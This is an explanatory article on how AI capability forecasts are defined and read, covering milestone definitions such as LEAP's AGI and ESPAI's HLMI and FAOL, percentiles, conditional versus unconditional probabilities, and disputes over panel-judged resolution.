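# AI Capability Forecasts Tied to Expert-Stated Milestones and the Uncertainty Conditional on Them

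## The vocabulary of AI capability forecasts

An AI capability forecast gives a date or a probability for artificial intelligence becoming able to do some described thing, such as every kind of office work. National policymakers, investors and the heads of AI laboratories use such forecasts. Forecasts that sound alike can differ by decades. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about how fast the technology will advance. The rest arises because forecasters use similar wording for different events, or attach different conditions to them.

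The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a group of specialists and experienced forecasters who answer questions about AI every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth round. The median expert gave an 80% probability that before 2100 most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and a median date of 2050 if they do agree. A headline would shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050". To read the full forecast correctly, a reader has to know what the question meant by AGI, what "median" means in each of its two uses, how the "if" affects the date, and who the experts were.

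### The milestone

A milestone is a described level of AI capability whose arrival a forecast dates or gives a probability for. The panel's question described AGI as an AI system on the market that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation whose work is mainly non-physical. The system must do this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it may cost at most five times as much as the human labour. The human standard is that of professionals in 2025.

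Forecasters rely on descriptions like this because "AI progress" has no natural unit. Someone forecasting sea level can use centimetres, but the easily counted quantities in AI are poor substitutes for capability. Computing power alone does not determine what a system can do, and a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) measures performance on those questions only. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems all score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Abilities are also uneven, so a system may write code like an expert and fail at elementary reasoning about physical objects. A system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very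 close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains.

Forecasting a milestone means answering a yes-or-no question, which requires no unit of capability, so the whole difficulty becomes describing the milestone. Some researchers think this difficulty can't be overcome for AGI, because if abilities stay uneven, there is no single dimension along which a threshold could lie. Sarma and colleagues reply that a definition requiring expert performance at *all* tasks remains coherent however uneven the systems are, since an uneven system simply hasn't met it yet. Such a definition makes it possible to ask whether AGI has been reached, but it helps less in judging how near AGI is, which anyone who gives a date also needs some view on.

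The description also determines which stage of a technology's spread the forecast concerns. In an example from the same review, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because the researcher is predicting when a capability will exist and the economist is predicting when its consequences will follow.

### The probability and the date

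To illustrate the statistical terms, suppose Ana is a forecaster whose milestone is a robot on sale that can clean any ordinary kitchen without help. She spreads 100 tokens, each worth one percentage point of probability, over future dates according to when she thinks the robot will arrive.

| Period | Tokens | Running total by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2030 | 10 | 10% |
| 2031–2035 | 15 | 25% |
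| 2036–2040 | 15 | 40% |
| 2041–2045 | 10 | 50% |
| 2046–2070 | 25 | 75% |
| 2071–2100 | 5 | 80% |
| After 2100, or never | 20 | |

The last column is Ana's cumulative distribution. For any year t, it gives the probability that the arrival year T is t or earlier, written F(t) = P(T ≤ t). This probability cannot fall as t increases.

A percentile comes from reading the same column in the other direction, from a probability to a year. Ana's 25th percentile is 2035, because her running total reaches 25% in that year, and her 75th is 2070. Her 50th percentile, or median, is 2045, so she thinks the robot is as likely as not to have arrived by then. The interquartile range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, in her case from 2035 to 2070. It holds the middle half of her probability, so she thinks there is an even chance that the robot will not arrive within it.

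A forecaster's median can differ from her single most likely date, though people often confuse the two. Ana's tokens are densest between 2031 and 2040, at three a year, but her late tokens move the median past that period, to the end of a five-year stretch with only two a year. She also can't give an average date, because some of her tokens stand for "never", which is not a year. This is one reason forecasters report medians. Some percentiles can be missing too. Ana has no 90th percentile before 2100 because her running total stops at 80%.

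### The condition

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. It is the share of futures meeting the condition in which the event also happens: P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B). If someone asks Ana for the chance that the robot arrives by 2040, given that it arrives by 2100, her 20 tokens for "after 2100, or never" drop out, leaving 80. Of those, 40 are on 2040 or earlier, so the answer is 40/80, or 50%. The condition moves her median five years earlier, to 2040, even though her beliefs have not changed.

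The panel's date of 2050 is conditional in the same way. It applies only to futures in which most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It does not account for the other futures, to which the median expert gave a 20% probability.

Conditions can also be part of a question's wording, where readers overlook them more easily. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an article on a large survey of researchers, gives dates for machines that outperform people at every task, assuming that science continues undisrupted. These dates therefore don't account for futures in which, say, a war halts research, however probable respondents think those futures are.

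### The forecaster

In "the median expert", "median" has its other sense, the middle of a group of people. Suppose four colleagues join Ana and the five give their own median years as 2033, 2041, 2045, 2058 and 2090. The group's median is Ana's 2045, while the average is about 2053. If the most sceptical colleague moved from 2090 to 2190, the average would rise by 20 years but the group's median would not change. That stability is useful, but it also means a median can conceal wide disagreement. A range therefore needs a label saying what it measures, since Ana's 2035 to 2070 shows one person's uncertainty, while 2033 to 2090 shows how far five people's answers differ.

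The "median expert" may not be one person. The panel's 80% is the median answer on whether the forecast event will happen, and 2050 is the median answer on when. An expert who gave the median probability could have given one of the earliest or latest dates, so there may be nobody on the panel who holds the combined forecast.

The date on which forecasters answered also matters. The panel's eighth round was open from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When it began, the evaluator METR estimated that the longest software task any AI system could complete with 80% success was one that takes a skilled person 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added a new Anthropic model to its results, and the estimate rose to 3 hours and 6 minutes. Panelists who answered after that could use evidence that earlier respondents did not have.

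Forecasts of this sort come mainly from large surveys of researchers, standing panels, and small teams that build explicit models.

Large surveys send the same questionnaire to as many AI researchers as will answer it. The longest-running is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which has gone to researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Hundreds or thousands of answers show the spread of opinion across the field, not just among its most quoted members, and repeating the questionnaire shows how opinion is changing. Surveys are less reliable on particular dates. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, responds to its critics in *FAQ*, where she describes the forecasts as rough estimates, better used to prompt closer analysis than as exact numbers to act on. She argues that the surveys are still worth running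 because nobody can avoid guessing. A government that rushes or regulates a technology is already relying on some view of the future, often an unstated one. This is a good reason to run the surveys, but not to trust any particular year in them. Surveys can also be slow. AI Impacts collected its fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. They can also miss the people closest to the work. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names.

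A standing panel surveys the same people repeatedly. In a repeated survey without a fixed panel, answers may shift only because different people replied. With its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute could compare the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters with those the same people gave nine months earlier. LEAP's members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments). Frequent rounds also allow questions about the next few months, which can soon be checked against events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's first report on the project, adds the aim of finding out why people believe what they do.

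Including both AI researchers and superforecasters on a panel is a sensible hedge, because Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding whether subject knowledge or forecasting skill matters more for predicting AGI. They cite research in which the pooled forecasts of skilled generalists matched or beat those of experts, but that research used well-specified questions, and AGI is hard to specify well.

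The third source is the explicit model, a set of equations that turns measured trends and stated assumptions into a distribution over dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's original model started from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes at a set success rate. The model used this to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would need.

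A model's main strength is that it shows which assumptions a date depends on. A critic can change one assumption, rerun the calculation and see how the date moves, which is not possible with a survey answer. But a precise output is not evidence of an accurate one. Sarma and colleagues warn that small changes in poorly known quantities can shift the results of some of these models by decades, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential ones. Forecasts made with models also still depend on personal judgment. The AI Futures Project, for example, reports separate forecasts for individual members of its team.

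### Calibration

Calibration is the usual test of whether to trust a forecaster's probabilities. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and so on. Suppose Ana has also answered 50 unrelated questions with "80%". If about 40 of those events happened, she is well calibrated at that level, and if only 28 did, she is overconfident. A single outcome is weak evidence about her calibration. If the kitchen robot has not appeared by 2100, an outcome Ana gave a 20% chance will have happened, which should occur about one time in five if she is well calibrated.

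A forecaster can be well calibrated and still unhelpful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

The test works only on questions whose outcomes are known, which include some about AI. The AI Digest collected forecasts of AI progress during 2025 in a survey, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the results. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI, however, is a one-time event that has not occurred, so nobody has a record of forecasting it. They add that people who do well on short-term, precise questions (will any system pass a given score by December?) may do badly on long-term, vague ones.

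The questions that have come due are also a skewed sample, because those with near deadlines come due first. They are not fully independent either. If AI advances faster than expected in some year, a forecaster may be too low on twenty benchmarks at once, which is closer to one error than to twenty independent ones.

Even so, parts of a long-range forecast can be checked early. Ana gave the robot a 10% chance of arriving by 2030. If it goes on sale in 2028, that is weak evidence against her forecasts. There could be strong evidence against them well before 2045 if her other milestones also kept arriving by dates to which she had given a chance of 10% or less.

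## What counts as a milestone, and who decides it has been reached

Suppose a company starts selling a kitchen-cleaning robot in 2028. It can clean nine kitchens out of ten, costs as much as a small house and breaks a glass about once a week. Ana's milestone was a robot on sale that can clean any ordinary kitchen without help, and reasonable people could disagree about whether this robot qualifies. Until they agree, nobody can say whether the event she gave a 10% chance by 2030 has happened. A forecast question therefore needs a resolution, meaning a rule and a procedure for settling the outcome.

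### What a description has to fix

People arguing about the robot would disagree over which kitchens count, how good a human cleaner it has to match, how much it may cost and how often it may fail. They might also disagree over whether one robot in a shop is enough or households have to be using them. Forecasters have to settle the same points when they describe AI milestones, and they do so in different ways.

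Milestones differ in the tasks they cover. Researchers who answered the 2023 round of ESPAI gave dates for 39 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and building a payment website from scratch, and for machines that outperform people at everything. LEAP's definition of AGI falls between these. It leaves out physical work, so the milestone can be reached even if no useful robots exist.

A phrase like "better than human workers" leaves open whether the workers are average, competent or the best alive. LEAP's definition uses the 90th percentile of professionals, as they performed in 2025. Fixing the year matters because professionals who use AI will probably get better at their jobs, which would otherwise raise the standard the machine has to beat.

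Cost limits vary between milestones. In ESPAI's question about machines outperforming people at every task, the machines must be cheaper than the workers. In a LEAP question about progress by 2030, the computing may cost no more than a suitable professional's 2025 salary for the same working time. LEAP's definition of AGI allows up to five times the cost of the human labour. If a person does a job for $100, a system that does it equally well for $300 meets only the limit in LEAP's AGI definition.

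The same LEAP question about 2030 requires reliability, typically defined as being at least as reliable as the people who did the job professionally in 2025. That standard is sensible but hard to check across a whole economy. METR instead builds reliability into its measurement by setting a success rate. In LEAP's eighth round, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI system would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. METR's published results can settle that question without a debate about what "reliable" means, but only for the kind of software task METR tests.

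A milestone's description also has to say whether it is reached when AI can do the work or when AI is actually doing it. Scott Alexander forecasts the two separately in *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of existing by 2034. He calls the time from AGI until AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs the diffusion gap, and gives a 25% chance that it is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten.

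Milestone definitions differ in whether a capability must be available or only possible. For its 39 narrow tasks, ESPAI counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year, even if no lab would choose to. LEAP's definition of AGI requires the system to be commercially available. A task could therefore count as feasible under ESPAI before anyone had built a system to do it, while a system that a lab kept off the market would not count as AGI under LEAP, even if it met the rest of the definition.

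### Every task and every occupation

ESPAI's organisers have always asked about human-level AI in two ways, which has created an accidental test of how much wording matters. As Grace and colleagues explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

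The two milestones sound almost identical, but the forecasts for them are far apart. The table shows the year the combined forecast reaches 50% in each survey round.

| Survey round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Portfolio reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. It gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 round, while the journal article gives 2060. The difference is probably rounding, because the article also describes the 2022 forecast as 37 years away, which would be 2059.

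Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date came one year closer while the FAOL date receded by 28 years. Both then dropped sharply in 2023, HLMI by 13 years and FAOL by 48, and again in 2024. Someone who followed only HLMI until 2022 would have concluded that researchers' expectations had barely changed, while someone who followed only FAOL would have thought that researchers were growing much more sceptical.

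The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is also a logical problem. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so HLMI cannot arrive before FAOL. The probability of FAOL by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the probability of HLMI. In the 2023 round it was much lower. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, while FAOL did not reach 10% until 2037 and was still below 50% in 2115.

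The organisers assigned the questions at random, so different kinds of respondents can't be the reason for the gap. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes it, and offer several possibilities.

The simplest explanation is a framing effect, in which people answer the same question differently because different wordings bring different things to mind. "Task" may suggest something short and well defined, like a benchmark item, while "occupation" suggests everything a surgeon does in a week.

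Respondents may also see a real difference between the two. A Forecasting Research Institute researcher who worked on LEAP's first report argued in an online discussion of it that people can reasonably dispute whether occupations are just tasks. Running a school, for instance, involves deciding what needs doing as well as doing it. But deciding what needs doing also looks like a task, and HLMI covers every task.

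The questions around the two milestones also differed. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and dated that too. After this exercise it is hard to give an early date for *all* occupations. Respondents who dated HLMI never had to picture the hardest case. If this explains the gap, the later date might be more carefully considered, or the exercise might have made people focus on an extreme case. The survey can't show which, because no group dated HLMI after imagining the hardest task.

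Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. That condition should make HLMI look earlier, but its effect would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. If respondents believed that HLMI had a 50% chance by 2047 without a major disruption and no chance with one, they would have to put the chance of such a disruption at 50% to bring their overall probability down to 25%.

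The survey also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extending that rate forward, Grace and colleagues obtained a median of 19 years until human-level performance, close to the 24 years forecast for HLMI in the same round and far from the 93 years for FAOL. This is only weak, indirect support for the earlier date, because each answer concerns one area of AI, whereas both milestones depend on the slowest area.

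Slow adoption of new technology should not explain the gap, because respondents were asked to think about feasibility and the definition of FAOL requires only that machines *could be built*. Sarma and colleagues mistakenly describe FAOL as an estimate that requires economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have misread the question in the same way, in which case part of the gap comes from them allowing for the decades employers may take to replace workers whom machines could already outperform.

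Grace explains that the organisers tested the questions on people who said aloud what they thought each one meant. The answers were still sensitive to framing, so the organisers kept every version in later rounds to let readers see the effect. That is the right policy for a survey. But the choice between "task" and "occupation" moves the answer by more than half a century, so neither 2042 nor 2098 can stand alone as the date by which researchers expect machines to surpass people.

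ESPAI also has no procedure for deciding when a milestone has been reached. When the organisers repeated the survey, they kept all the narrow tasks from 2016, including any they would judge AI to have already achieved. This preserves the comparison between rounds, but one respondent may give a future date for a task that another thinks AI has already achieved.

### One name, several kinds of AGI

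LEAP's definition of AGI is much more detailed, but the Forecasting Research Institute gives two versions of it in its post about the eighth round. The main text sets out the criteria just before the results, and a footnote to an earlier mention of AGI timelines defines the event in one sentence.

| | Main text | Footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Human standard | 90th-percentile professional, as of 2025 | Top human performance, with no year |
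| Tasks | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | The "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks |
| Cost | At most five times the human labour | No limit |
| Availability | On the market | On the market |

A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. It might outperform nine in ten lawyers, and do as well in every other office occupation, but lose to the best people in each. That system would meet only the main definition. A system that outperforms the world's best at nearly all office work would meet the footnote's definition, but it would fail the main one if it were very bad at an air traffic controller's job or cost twenty times as much as the people it could replace.

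The post gives both as the institute's definition and does not explain the difference. Panelists more likely answered based on the version in the main text, because it accompanies the results and lists each criterion. But a panelist who had the footnote's "top human performance" in mind would have good reason to give a later date than one thinking of the 90th percentile.

Under a looser definition, some researchers think AGI has already been reached. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. It described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones outside its original training, at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within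 two years. This definition has no cost limit, and "a wide range" is a much lower bar than 90% of the tasks in every office occupation.

The low bar may be only part of the explanation. In the same poll, 5.9% said that artificial superintelligence already exists, meaning a system considerably better than the best human experts across many intellectual fields. Researchers evidently disagree about what today's systems can do as well as about what the terms mean. AGI dates from this poll and from LEAP are barely comparable.

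Companies also comment on whether a milestone has been reached. When OpenAI released its Astra model in 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might mark the beginning of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. A developer knows its own system better than outsiders do, but it also profits from the announcement, which is one reason to want a judge with no commercial interest.

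### A panel as the judge

LEAP's designers had such a judge available in the panel itself. The project surveys specialists, superforecasters, and members of the general public. Its rounds have covered robotics, the economic effects of AI, security and geopolitics, and AI's role in research and development. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the project's first report, covers 18 questions.

Most of LEAP's questions have answers that anyone can look up later, such as a benchmark score or a country's electricity use. For others, the institute uses panel-judged (or "intersubjective") resolution, in which the outcome is whatever a panel of experts later says it is. The AGI question is one of these, so the median expert's 80% and 2050 refer to more than half of the panelists *agreeing* that AGI exists, not to the existence of a system that meets the definition.

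One argument for voting on whether a milestone has been reached is that a vote always gives an answer, even when nobody knows how to measure the milestone. In the eighth round, panelists also forecast where AI's impact by 2040 would fall on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of inventions by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, "technology of the century", the level of electricity. No instrument will show in 2040 whether AI has mattered as much as electricity. LEAP's AGI is almost as hard to measure, since a full test would compare a system with leading professionals on thousands of tasks in hundreds of occupations, which would take much more work than a vote.

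The institute can score forecasts once a question has an answer. It wants to learn over time which groups forecast well, and it can't do that with questions whose outcome stays in dispute. Scoring also gives panelists a reason to be careful. Ezra Karger, a researcher at the institute, gives another argument using an imaginary panelist called Bob, who will insist that progress has been rapid whatever happens. The institute would learn nothing useful by asking Bob for his own view, but it might if it asked him to predict what his colleagues will say and rewarded him for being right.

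The main objection is that forecasters end up predicting opinion. Someone who answers honestly has to combine three judgments: how likely the event is, how likely the panel is to recognise it if it happens, and how likely the panel is to announce it if it hasn't. If these are p, h and f, the right answer is

p × h + (1 − p) × f.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal imagines a forecaster who gives rapid AI progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of recognising rapid progress if it happens and a 20% chance of reporting it if it doesn't. Her probability that the panel will report rapid progress should therefore be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, well above the 23% she gives to rapid progress itself.

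The distortion occurs even if the panel is equally likely to err in either direction. If it errs with probability e, the formula becomes p + e(1 − 2p), which pulls answers towards 50%. With a 10% error rate, a forecaster whose belief is 23% answers 28%, and one whose belief is 80% answers 74%. The answer equals the belief only if the forecaster trusts the panel completely or happens to think that its possible errors cancel out.

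Relying on expert agreement to decide when a milestone has been reached can also distort the forecast year. If experts take five years to accept that a system meets the definition, a perfect forecaster would give a date five years after the system appeared. Enthusiasm could instead make the date too early, since most experts might agree after an impressive product launch and change their minds a year later.

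The panel's membership will also change, since a question that runs to 2100 will outlast nearly everyone who now answers it. If future recruits come mainly from AI companies, the panel may declare AGI sooner than a panel of economists would on the same evidence. Today's forecasters therefore have to guess whom the institute will recruit decades from now. Members voting in 2070 would also have to compare machines with the professionals of 2025, whom few of them would have seen at work.

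These objections matter least when the outcome is obvious. If a future system plainly does all office work for a few cents, nearly any panel will agree within months that the milestone has been reached. The objections matter most near the threshold, where AI could remain for years because its abilities are uneven.

### The dispute over slow, moderate and rapid progress

One question in LEAP's first round shows how easily panel-judged answers can mislead. Panelists read three scenarios, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress, for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer.

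The institute announced in its post *Introducing LEAP* that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) raised several objections to the question and to this way of reporting its results.

One objection was that the results left out the words "best matching". Panelists had considered which scenario would be the "best matching" one, with no option to reject all three, so the best match could still be a poor one. If AI in 2030 is somewhat closer to the rapid description than to the moderate one but has cured no cancers, "rapid" is the best match even though the rapid scenario has not come true. Similarly, a complete halt in AI research would count as "slow progress" because that is the nearest description available. One of the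 LEAP report's authors agreed that the results needed the qualification and promised to add it.

Bouchard also argued that the slow scenario was far too ambitious to be the bottom of the scale, calling it close to AGI or AGI outright. Respondents might treat it as the least that could happen and raise their expectations. The report's author replied that the question was never meant to cover extreme outcomes, that other LEAP questions do so, and that a longer list of scenarios would tire respondents. The author also said that some people thought the slow scenario had already been achieved. This last point weakens the question, because if informed people in 2025 can disagree about whether one description is almost AGI or already achieved, a panel in 2030 may also disagree about which description fits.

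The most serious objection, which Bouchard raised and titotal developed, was that the numbers were predicted vote shares, not probabilities. The question asked "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress as best matching the general level of AI progress. Bouchard compared this with election forecasting, where a prediction that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. A candidate reliably ahead by that much is close to certain to win.

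Two imaginary panelists show the difference. Ben is sure that the panel will split, with 60% choosing "moderate", 25% "slow" and 15% "rapid". Chloe expects the panel to be unanimous, with a 60% chance that everyone chooses "moderate" and a 40% chance that everyone chooses "rapid".

| | Expected share for "moderate" | Chance that "moderate" gets the most votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 60% | Near 100% |
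| Chloe | 60% | 60% |

Both should write 60% on the form, so an analyst couldn't tell their answers apart. Ben's answer doesn't show what he thinks about AI. He may be convinced that progress will be rapid and that most of his colleagues will fail to notice.

The expected share equals the probability of the scenario only on the assumption that the panel will be unanimous and correct. Chloe's answer can therefore be read as a probability if she trusts the panel's verdict. Without that assumption, the published figure could correspond to many different probabilities. For example, a panelist might expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it otherwise. If her answer is 23%, she gives rapid progress a probability of only about 4%, because 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% is roughly 23%.

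Panelists would also need to know how the institute scores them, as titotal points out. Suppose a panelist has those same expectations about the vote but gives rapid progress a 23% chance. LEAP's penalty grows with the square of the error, so her best answer is the average over the possible outcomes, about 36%. If the penalty grew in proportion to the error, her best answer would be the median outcome, 20%. Few people will do this calculation in the middle of a long survey, and titotal doubts that many did.

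There is direct evidence that some respondents answered a different question. The scenario descriptions run to three and a half pages and don't restate the question at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said afterwards that he had misread it. The report itself had described the answers incorrectly in two ways, as the chance of rapid progress in its main text and as the probability that panelists would choose each scenario in a footnote. If some respondents gave vote shares and others gave their own probabilities, the average of 23% mixes the two in unknown proportions.

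By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors" the rapid scenario, and *Introducing LEAP* carried the same correction. Karger maintained that the point was useful but did not greatly affect the results, because several pieces of evidence support each of the report's five main findings. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stands, but replied that this was one of only a few questions about AI progress in general, and the one readers were most likely to quote.

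Both are right about that much, but the correction only fixes how the answers are described. It can't show what respondents meant by them, so the 23% should not be used to estimate how likely rapid progress is, in either the old wording or the new.

titotal's proposed remedy is to ask separate questions. Panelists would first give their own probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress. They would then give the chance that each answer will be the panel's most common one, and the share of the panel they expect to agree with them if progress does turn out to be rapid. The institute could score the questions about the panel, while the first would show what people believe about AI. The cost is a longer survey, which tires respondents and makes their answers less careful. For a question that readers will quote as a forecast of the decade, it seems a cost worth paying.

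### When progress is uneven

Even with better questions, the scenarios themselves would be hard to judge, because different capabilities may match different scenarios. For example, by the end of 2030 AI could write software better than any human engineer, which goes beyond the rapid description, while household robots match the slow one. In some modern homes, these robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher, but more slowly than most people and with occasional human help.

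In such a world, neither HLMI nor FAOL would have arrived, because HLMI covers all tasks, including cleaning a kitchen, and FAOL covers all occupations, including cleaning. LEAP's AGI might have arrived, though, if AI had done as well in other office occupations as in software, because its definition does not involve robots.

The scenario question would be harder to settle. Its instructions state that some capabilities may advance faster than others and that panelists should choose the scenario that fits best "in sum". They do not say how much each capability should count, so panelists who agree on every fact could still split among all three scenarios. Suppose software has advanced rapidly and household robots slowly, and slow progress scores 0, moderate 1 and rapid 2. A panelist who weights the two equally gets an average of 1 and chooses "moderate", although neither technology has made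 moderate progress. Anyone who gives software between a quarter and three-quarters of the weight will also land nearest to "moderate". A software engineer who gives it more will choose "rapid", and someone who cares mostly about housework and gives it less will choose "slow".

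## Conditional and unconditional uncertainty

Even when everyone agrees on what a milestone means, a forecast of it may apply to only some possible futures. An unconditional forecast covers all of them. In LEAP's ninth round, for example, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). That estimate has to account for wars, bans and stalled research as well as smooth progress. A conditional forecast assumes that some condition holds, so its spread covers only part of the forecaster's uncertainty.

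### From 2050 to an unconditional date

The AGI forecast from LEAP's eighth round included an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, and the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives the unconditional probabilities.

| Year | Chance by then, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Chance by then, across all futures |
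|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median falls between 2050 and 2065, and is near 2057 if the probability between those years is spread evenly. The unconditional interquartile range is also wider, running from about 2042 to about 2090, while the conditional one spans 26 years, from 2039 to 2065. The 2090 figure is a rough guess, because the published forecast has no percentile between 2065 and 2100.

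The Forecasting Research Institute states the condition in the text of its post, but the heading above it gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Someone who read only the heading would think experts see a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, when their answers imply about 40%.

The error is modest only because 80% is a high probability, and the same heading would fit forecasts with lower ones. With the same conditional dates and a two-in-three chance of agreement, the unconditional median would be 2065. With a 50% chance, it would be the very end of the century, and with anything less, there would be no median before 2100.

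The 40% also only approximates what panelists believe, because it multiplies the medians of the answers to two separate questions. An example with three imaginary panelists shows how this approximation can be wrong.

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Elif | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Femi | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

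Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, which is twice the median of the panelists' own views and not close to any of them. If Elif and Femi swapped their answers to the second question, Elif would give AGI by 2050 a 40% chance and Femi 8%, so the median would be 40% and the error would disappear. Multiplying medians generally works well when people who think AGI more likely also expect it sooner, because the same person then tends to be in the middle on both questions.

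Some evidence suggests that forecasters' answers are linked in this way. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. That finding concerns different questions, so it offers only mild reassurance about the 40%. The institute could settle the matter by multiplying each panelist's two answers and then taking the median of the products.

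### Why a cut-off makes the date earlier

LEAP's conditional median is earlier than its unconditional one for a purely arithmetical reason. If F(t) is again the probability of arrival by year t, and c is the cut-off, then

P(arrival by t, given arrival by c) = F(t) / F(c).

Since F(c) is usually less than 1, dividing by it raises the probability for every earlier year, so the running total reaches 50% sooner. An earlier cut-off has a stronger effect. A cut-off of 2100 moved Ana's median for her kitchen robot from 2045 to 2040, and a cut-off of 2045 would move it to 2035. Two surveys with different cut-offs can therefore get different dates from people with the same beliefs.

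A forecaster can become more sceptical and still give an earlier conditional date. Suppose Ana decides that if the robot hasn't arrived by 2045, the companies working on it will probably give up, and she moves her 25 tokens for 2046–2070 to "never". Her chance of a robot by 2100 drops from 80% to 55%, but her conditional median moves from 2040 to about 2036. Someone who saw only the median would think she had become more optimistic. The same could happen if LEAP repeated its AGI question, so a change in the conditional date means little without the change in the probability that the condition is met.

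### Four kinds of condition

LEAP conditions on the milestone occurring before a deadline, which is the easiest kind of condition to remove. If the panel doesn't agree before 2100, it can't have agreed by 2050, so the unconditional probability of agreement by 2050 is the conditional probability multiplied by the probability of agreement before 2100.

Many forecasts instead rest on a background assumption. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to date HLMI on the assumption that science continues undisrupted. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A milestone could still arrive if such an assumption failed, so the unconditional forecast has two parts. If Y is the milestone arriving on time and B is the assumption, then

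P(Y) = P(Y given B) × P(B) + P(Y given not B) × P(not B).

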